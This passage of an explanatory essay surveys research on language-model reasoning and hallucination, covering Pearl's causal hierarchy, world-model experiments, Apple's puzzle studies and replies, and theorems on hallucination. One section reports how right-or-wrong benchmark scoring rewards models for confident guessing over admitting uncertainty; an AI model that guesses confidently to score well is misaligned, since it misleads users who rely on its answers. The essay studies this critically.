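In 2026 the leading systems can get the exact product by writing and running a line of code. Marcus allowed for this in his post, writing that some kind of hybrid might well work. But multiplication has turned out to be a poor guide to general mathematical ability, since systems built around language models have helped to prove famous conjectures.

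### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl's objection would apply even to a network that had learned every pattern in its data. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, association, covers what one observation tells us about another. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if we did something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if we had acted differently. He places deep learning on the first level, and in a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine he described its achievements as "just curve fitting".

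An invented example shows how the first two levels can give different answers. A hospital treats 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90 of 100 recovered | 320 of 400 recovered |
| Severe illness | 160 of 400 recovered | 30 of 100 recovered |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

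A system that simply predicts recovery will correctly expect patients on the drug to do worse, 50% against 70%. But the drug helps. It raises recovery from 80% to 90% among mild cases and from 30% to 40% among severe ones. If the hospital gave it to everyone, the recovery rate would be

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%

and if it gave it to no one, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. The "do" is Pearl's notation for setting something deliberately instead of observing it.

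No program, however clever, could work this out from the records alone, because the calculation depends on knowing that the illness was severe before the doctors prescribed the drug. Suppose the rows of the table instead recorded low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment, and the drug did harm by raising blood pressure. If nothing else influenced who took it, the right comparison would be the bottom row, and giving everyone the drug would lower recovery from 70% to 50%. The correct advice would be the opposite, even though the numbers are identical. Records of a million more patients wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the same percentages.

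The third level is harder still. It concerns questions such as whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. A perfect experiment would show that 40% of such patients recover with the drug and 30% without. If the drug never harms anyone, three-quarters of those who recover on it would have recovered anyway. But the experiment would give the same result if 40% of patients recovered only with the drug, another 30% only without it, and the rest never. In that case, nobody who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it.

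Defenders of language models have two replies. The first is that text, unlike a table of hospital records, contains reports of experiments, instructions, accounts of mistakes and explanations of why things happened. A model can learn from a medical article that a trial found a drug effective, just as a student can. In a 2023 interview with Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine, Pearl acknowledged that language models get around the limit he had described because their training text already contains people's causal knowledge. He has since maintained that scaling can't remove the limit, and that these models summarise world models that people have written down instead of discovering them from raw data.

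The second reply is that AI systems can act. A system that assigns the drug to patients by coin toss is running an experiment, and the results directly answer second-level questions. Systems that learn by trial and error have always changed their surroundings and observed the effects.

These replies considerably narrow Pearl's objection. It is a mathematical fact about what anyone can infer from passive data, so a symbolic program with only the hospital's records would face the same limit. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer symbols to neural networks, though it is a reason to doubt that a model trained on records alone, however large, will discover causes that nobody has described.

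### Does good prediction produce a world model?

Some theorists argue that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a version of this. If an agent can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions, which an algorithm can extract. A 2026 paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance. The theorem does not establish which existing systems are general enough for it to apply.

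Experiments on narrower systems are less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's laws, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the mass of one body but not on distance.

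They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move had taught the networks little beyond what that task required.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few values of the force on it, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt never said that the numbers were forces. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied here.

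Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to Vafa and colleagues' decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network at first treated the bins as unrelated words, so it had to learn which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the network more robust. When the network was given the past 100 positions, its internal activity closely tracked the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits. When it was given only the past two, its activity tracked the force, as in Newton's.

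Architecture can therefore make a big difference, and a transformer doesn't need a built-in law of gravity to represent force. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew Newton's equations need only two. The Keplerian network also predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not favour the Newtonian one. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, as *The Objective Decides* (2026) shows for physical quantities that stay constant over time.

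Systems built to model the world have similar trouble. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three of them on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. One, LeWM, belongs to the family of designs that LeCun favours. The other two often earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one system that were trained to earn rewards and planned with its world model alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks if it had learned from images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since an agent with one task needs only enough knowledge for that task.

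*AnyGoal* (2026) reports a failure much like the one on SCAN. A world model trained on demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block did badly when the goal was to avoid the block. Every position and movement was familiar, but the combinations were unusual.

Language models that predict the effects of actions have transferred better, at least on text-based tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer will respond to an agent's commands. In one experiment, the last stage of training used only examples from the command line, where the model's score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose on three kinds of task left out of that stage, from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 in using other software tools. The model had already read a great deal about computers, so these tasks were hardly new to it,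 but the improvement in web search suggests that it learned more than the format of command-line output.

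## What do the papers on reasoning failures show?

Two papers by researchers at Apple are the critics' best-known evidence that language models don't really reason. In the first, from October 2024, the researchers changed school mathematics problems in ways that should hardly matter. In the second, from June 2025, they made puzzles longer until the models failed.

### The small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on variations of questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The original questions had been public since 2021, so models might have been trained on the answers. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each.

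They also made some problems harder by adding clauses. A question about the price of a phone call, for example, gained a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. To other problems they added a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

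The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

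New names and numbers made little difference to the best models. Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on how much the scores varied between versions of the questions. Gemma2-9B, a smaller model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. But its average was 79%, and a student with a fixed 79% chance of getting each question right would vary at least that much by luck. In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop from the original questions to the altered ones is not significant under a statistical test other researchers prefer.

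The irrelevant statements lowered scores far more, and chance can't explain the drop. Even o1-preview lost almost 19 points. When a question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, the model took 10% off a bill that should have used this year's prices. Showing models eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers made no real difference for some, though others improved a lot.

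Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps from their training data and were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", which goes further than their results. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model might reasonably guess that it should use the five small kiwis. Children may well make the same mistake, but the researchers didn't test any. Stronger models also score steadily higher, which is hard to explain if models completely lack the ability.

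In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus called the kiwi result "particularly damning", compared it with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences from 2017, and argued that nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation. His point about reliability is stronger than the kiwi paper's point about reasoning, because an agent that got a quarter of its sums wrong when someone mentioned inflation would be of little use however it reasoned.

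### From three blocks to twenty

Marcus's essay also cited Subbarao Kambhampati's tests of OpenAI's o1, in which accuracy dropped sharply as the problems grew. Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and Kaya Stechly used Blocks World, a standard planning exercise in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In September 2024 they reported that o1-preview solved about 98% of problems with three to five blocks, but only about 24% of a set with six to twenty blocks, which needed at least 20 steps. When they disguised the small problems by replacing the action words with unrelated ones such as "attack" and "feast", accuracy fell to about 53%. That was still a large improvement on earlier language models, which had scored under 5% on the disguised version. A conventional planning program solved all the small problems in a fraction of a second each.

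In the second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test more systematically. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

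There were three puzzles besides Blocks World. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

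On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both scored close to zero. Claude with reasoning solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but it rarely solved seven disks and almost never solved eight. R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine. Claude did much worse at River Crossing, where it failed with only three pairs. That puzzle takes 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth.

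The paper also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude sometimes went wrong earlier on a 12-disk tower than on a 10-disk one. When the researchers put the complete solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the model still failed at about the same size. This last result is the hardest to explain if the models understood the puzzle and only struggled to find a plan.

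### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves,

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten disks therefore take 1,023 moves. If each move is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and one wrong move ruins the attempt, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 to the power of 1,023.

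| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A solver who looks almost perfect on five disks is nearly hopeless on twelve, though its skill at each move hasn't changed.

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun argued that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed" because their errors compound. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

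The last assumption is the weakest, because a model can write that the previous step was wrong and try another, even though it can't delete a token it has written. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and its chance of finishing the ten-disk tower rises from 36% to 90%. It will still fail on a long enough task, but the better it gets at catching errors, the longer the tasks it can finish.

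Shojaee and colleagues found that models from early 2025 corrected themselves only some of the time. On moderately difficult puzzles, Claude often found the right solution after trying wrong ones. On hard puzzles, it tended to settle on a wrong answer early and spend the rest of its reasoning on it.

Software around the model can correct its mistakes instead. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the 20-disk tower, all 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They told a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the strategy and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, the software collected answers until one had come up enough times more than any other. The experiment shows that a model that sometimes makes mistakes can be part of a system that finishes a very long task, but it doesn't show that the model could plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

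Independent errors don't fully explain Apple's results either. If errors were independent, a model that solves 80% of seven-disk towers should solve about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of eight-disk ones, which take about twice as many moves. Claude solved almost none. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that small random errors build up as the task gets longer, which can make accuracy fall more steeply than independent errors would. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the labels shuffled so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple study, and the paper's error model fitted the curve.

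The paper concludes that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning, but whether that is right depends on what counts as reasoning. Critics could answer that following a known rule 255 times without losing track is what they mean by symbol manipulation.

### A joke with real objections in it

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most popular reply to *The Illusion of Thinking*, was a joke. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen listed it as an author until the preprint server's rules required him to remove it. The Decoder quoted him as saying that watching the paper go viral was "kind of scary". In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) reproduced Lawsen's explanation of why so many people took it seriously. A researcher had told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality.

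The original version made a serious mistake in assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, it estimated that a model limited to 64,000 tokens would run out of space at six or seven disks, almost exactly where Apple had found the collapse. According to Lawsen's corrected version, a human reader suggested the assumption, and Claude's draft had got the point right.

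Marcus was delighted, and in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* he called the reply an "error-ridden joke" and those still sharing it "pathetic". Some of the reply's objections were right, however, despite its origin.

At Lawsen's corrected figure of 10 tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The original Apple study included larger towers whose solutions no model could have written out in full, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain why accuracy collapsed at that size.

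Lawsen then argued that models stop early to keep their answers short. He quoted one output that read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This probably explains some of the failures and some of the decline in written reasoning. It doesn't explain wrong moves, and on eight-disk towers the first error usually came after only 40 or 50 moves. An 11-move river crossing is also short enough to write out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested this objection more directly by asking for a few moves at a time, or by having two models take turns. The models still had trouble at around eight disks.

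Apple's River Crossing tests included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve. The researchers had marked every model wrong on them. In their revised paper, they don't directly acknowledge this mistake, and say only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs. They dropped those cases and pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle is solvable.

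*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* complicates that answer, because the models it tested solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable. Puzzles that large are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and the solution then follows an easy pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and so on. Three pairs with a two-person boat is a smaller but trickier puzzle, so the number of pairs or moves is a poor measure of how hard River Crossing is.

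Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software in a mathematics exam hasn't shown any understanding of integration. Reciting a textbook program is indeed weak evidence of reasoning, but failing to type out hundreds of moves is also weak evidence against it. A better test would use a new puzzle for which a model had to invent the program.

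Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, made the strongest reply in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He argued that the Apple team had passed over mundane explanations in favour of a grand one. He saw no sharp line between real reasoning and rules of thumb, such as those people use to catch a ball instead of solving equations. He also questioned judging a model without its usual tools, since even ordinary chatbots can run code. He is right if the goal is to predict what AI products will do, but the Apple researchers were asking the narrower question of what the network can do by itself. Whether a model's use of code vindicates the advocates of symbols is a separate dispute.

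Many adults would also make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Marcus accepted this as a real weakness in the argument, but answered that people invented computers precisely to do long calculations without errors. That is a good reason to want machines that are more reliable than people, but it doesn't address whether the models reason. If failing at eight disks proves that a solver can't reason, then many people can't reason either.

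Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the paper, gave Marcus a better answer. He said the team was worried that models did no better when given the method, and wasn't arguing that humans have no limits. But without a group of people working under the same conditions, nobody knows how much the method would have helped people.

### From paper to headline

Marcus's essay about the paper, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, became his newsletter's most widely read post. In it he linked the results to his 1998 experiments and wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI now seemed "truly remote". He quoted the investor Josh Wolfe's joke that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" the models' reasoning. But he also discussed the weakness about human solvers, expected language models to stay useful for coding and writing for at least a decade, and said that deep learning wasn't dead. Kambhampati, calmer still,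 told Marcus that the models' failure to learn a single reliable algorithm was "not a complete deal killer".

The headlines left most of this out. A post on X announcing that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" had 12 million views. The Guardian published Marcus's essay under a headline about billion-dollar AIs breaking down "over puzzles a child can do". Marcus had written that a bright seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi with practice, which is true of small towers, but the models could solve those too.

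Shojaee and colleagues were more careful than that. They found that reasoning models had a clear advantage on puzzles of medium difficulty, and concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers". They acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". But they also chose a title that goes further than their conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, thought the work was fine but objected to how people were presenting it. The software developer Simon Willison considered the paper a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose language models' failings, and thought it had received far more attention than it deserved.

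In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the objections and predicted that scores of papers would reinforce the result. He also argued that a bigger model wouldn't reassure users, because if one model succeeds at six disks and fails at eight, they can't predict where the next one will fail and have to test everything. This is probably the most useful practical lesson of the Apple study, and it doesn't depend on what counts as reasoning.

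### Tests in 2026

Some of the papers Marcus predicted have appeared. In one from February 2026, Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University tested robots on a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi. Some robots ran on vision-language-action models, which are related to language models and turn camera images and instructions into movements. Another combined a neural network with a symbolic planner. This hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model. On a four-block version that neither kind had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

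In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus called the study a vindication of the Apple paper. The study is good evidence that a planner helps on a task with clear rules. The evidence about language models' reasoning is weaker, because a robot can also fail by dropping a block, and the systems the hybrid beat were not reasoning models. Marcus himself pointed out that the hybrid was built for this one purpose, whereas he wants a general system that can work out what each new task needs.

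In April, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) published a broader replication, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, came from the Apple study. The models again did well on small versions and much worse on larger ones, often losing more than 50 percentage points. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and progress on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

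Their interpretation is less convincing. They argue that accuracy should fall gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. But the formula they give for how errors add up over the Tower of Hanoi's moves produces a sharp drop even for a solver that applies the right method with 99.9% accuracy on each move. They also define the collapse point as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, and almost any declining curve has such a point. The results show that the models of early 2026 still had limits on these puzzles, but not whether those models were following an algorithm or matching patterns.

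Newer models have become much better at simpler chains of reasoning. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can connect a series of facts, such as "A equals B" and "B equals C". DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode had trouble as soon as it had to combine two facts. With reasoning on, its error rate was about 1% even on the largest problems, and GPT-5-mini did equally well. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got about 22% wrong.

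These results are strong evidence against LeCun's formula as a forecast, since the models that write the most tokens make the fewest mistakes. Errors still accumulate, though. An updated version of R1, the model that had failed at nine disks, kept its error rate below 1% on this task, but the rate rose slowly as the chains grew longer.

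## Is hallucination an unfixable property of language models?

In an experiment he published in 2001, Marcus trained a small neural network on facts about 16 people and then on one more fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned this, but it also predicted that 11 of the other 15 people had won.

The network made this mistake because it stored every fact in the same set of weights. People with similar properties activate many of the same units, so a change that links Esther to the lottery also links people like her to it. This overlap also makes networks useful. When a network built by David Rumelhart and Peter Todd learned that an emu is a bird, it correctly inferred that emus have feathers and wings. But when it learned that a penguin is a bird that can't fly, it classed penguins as fish, with gills and scales as well as feathers. Marcus called such errors "the inevitable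 downside" of automatic generalisation. A system with a separate record for each individual, like a database, avoids them because a new fact about Esther changes only her entry.

Other researchers had already found that mixing the new fact with old ones during training partly solved the problem. Marcus thought this was implausible as a theory of memory, because the network had to be retrained on all 56 old facts every time it was trained on the new one, and people don't do that when they hear about a lottery win. But engineers can train a network this way, and the training of a large language model does mix facts about millions of people. Today's models should therefore confuse people with each other less than the Esther experiment suggests.

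Language models still hallucinate sometimes. In May 2025 a friend sent the comedian Harry Shearer a biography of him written by Google's AI. It correctly said that he had acted in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it called him British, when he comes from Los Angeles. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus argued that words for actors and comedians often appear near the word "British", and that a language model has no database of records to correct the association. If he is right, models should tend to give people the properties of similar people, especially people the training text says little about. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus also said that some errors would remain even with perfect training data.

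The theory doesn't predict how many errors a model will make, and it explains some better than others. The same biography called Shearer's character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and neither Shearer nor Marcus knew of anyone by that name. Several researchers have tried to go further and prove mathematically that language models must hallucinate.

### A truth designed to defeat the model

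Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with a row for every language model at every stage of its training, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a column for every possible question, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now define the correct answers, f, so that

f(s_i) ≠ h_i(s_i) for every i

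We run model 0 on question 0 and declare an answer different from its output correct, then do the same with model 1 and question 1, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table therefore gets at least one question wrong. A computer could follow this procedure, so the correct answers are computable. A variation on the procedure makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof holds for any design, any prompt and any amount of training data, but its assumptions about truth are more questionable. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer and counts any other output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It also lets the recipe decide what the correct answers are. The theorem shows that for any model, someone could define a set of correct answers, at least one of which the model would get wrong. It doesn't show that the model gets facts about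 the real world wrong at any particular rate. A different program that follows the recipe answers all the same questions correctly.

A model's infinitely many unavoidable errors might also never affect anyone, because people will only ever ask a finite number of questions and the errors could all lie among questions too long for anyone to type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that the errors exist but disputes that they matter in practice.

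The theorem doesn't support the case for symbolic AI either, because it applies to every program that always gives an answer, whether it is a neural network, a database or a neurosymbolic hybrid.

### Facts that appear only once

A proof about how often models err would be more useful. Adam Kalai, now at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech gave one for calibrated models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it writes with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

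Their argument uses a method, due to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Turing's method then estimates that 200/1,000, or 20%, of birthday statements in new text will be about people who weren't in the training text at all. A calibrated model has to set aside about 20% of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. It can't know those dates, so if it spreads its guesses evenly over the year, about

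0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

of the birthdays it states will be wrong, even though every birthday in its training text was right.

The general result is that, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

h ≥ s − m − 300T/F − 7/√n

where h is the hallucination rate, s is the share of facts that appear exactly once and m measures how far the model is from calibration. T is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, F is the number of plausible false ones and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if false statements vastly outnumber true ones and there is plenty of data. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that no rule predicts the facts. An example is who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. It also assumes that no single unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

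The proof doesn't depend on neural networks. A symbolic program trained to produce calibrated text would make the same mistakes, so the result supports Marcus's claim that perfect data wouldn't be enough, but not his claim that the fault lies in how networks store facts. His explanation better fits another kind of error, the invented reference. Most published papers are mentioned many times on the web, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make up titles. They suggested that a model might lack the capacity to store all the titles, and blending them is a plausible result. They found no statistical reason for arithmetic errors either.

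Despite the paper's title, they wrote that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The result applies to a model that imitates its training text, and developers can train the model further so that it no longer does. The people who wrote about those birthdays knew the dates, so a model that answers "I don't know" imitates them poorly but doesn't state a falsehood.

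### Tasks that need too much computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the limited amount of computation a transformer performs. It uses roughly N² × d operations to process a prompt of N tokens, however difficult the question, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. They report that a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether it was asked to explain renewable energy or solve an algebra puzzle.

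Some tasks need more steps than that. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes about n^k steps, which quickly exceeds any fixed limit as k grows. If a task needs more steps than a model performs, the model can only get it right by accident, and Sikka and Sikka count accidental correct answers as hallucinations too.

The theorem is reasonable as a limit on a single pass through the network. But the network runs again for every token it writes, so a model that writes out its working at length gets more computation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each pass can still do only the same amount of computation and because models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The first reason is weak, since a hard calculation can consist of many easy steps, as long multiplication does. The second is a fair practical point, but it depends on how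 many tokens a company is willing to pay for. Like LeCun's compounding-error formula, the theorem has little bearing on a model that can keep working.

One of their own examples also weakens the argument. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, which they say is too many. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² numbers, so its length N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The model may still get the answer wrong, but not because it performs too few operations.

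They also argue that one AI agent can't reliably check another's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. For instance, confirming by brute force that a route around 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. Checking is harder than doing for some tasks, but not all. A standard randomised method checks the product of two n × n matrices in about n² steps with a very small chance of error, and checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding it.

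A model could also decline a task too big for it, which takes very little computation. No program, symbolic or neural, can finish a task that needs more steps than it has time for. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and they list combining a model with more rigorous methods as one possible remedy.

### Why models guess

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala returned to the problem with two more researchers from OpenAI in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

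They explained errors like this by comparing writing with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods, picked at random from a total of F. To use a language model as the judge, count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/F. They proved that

g ≥ 2c − V/F − δ

where g is the share of the model's own output that is false, c is the share of test statements it misjudges, V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. If V/F and δ are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

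The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a relatively high probability and may well write it. If it rejects a true one, the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must then spread the missing probability among statements to which it gives low probability, and nearly all of those are false. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test. For birthdays absent from the training data, the judge does no better than a coin toss, so c is close to a half and nearly everything the model writes about them will be wrong.

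This bound applies to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates. It would combine a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have little use, but it disproves the claim that every system must hallucinate.

They blame the errors of finished chatbots partly on how developers test them. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. The table gives its expected score.

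| Marking scheme | Guesses when unsure | Says "I don't know" when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 70 | 60 |
| 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, 0 for "I don't know" | −20 | 60 |

Under the first scheme, the guesser wins by 10 points and also makes 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, while only the tenth could give any credit for admitting uncertainty. A company that trains its models to do well on such tests is training them to give confident guesses when they are uncertain.

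They propose that mainstream tests should state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used in the table, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the aim as "behavioral calibration", meaning that a model should express uncertainty when it is uncertain. This is a different goal from matching the training text.

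The argument is convincing within its limits, but three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which can change its own training without waiting for other people to change their tests. The proposal works only if models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signs of this ability in models' internal activity and in their answers to further questions. This is evidence against Marcus's claim that language models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood". The signs are imperfect, but a model can guess less often without perfect self-knowledge.

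### Right, wrong or declined

OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much guessing matters. The error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the models couldn't search the web and the test's makers chose questions that earlier models tended to get wrong. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
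|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 20% | 79% | 1% |

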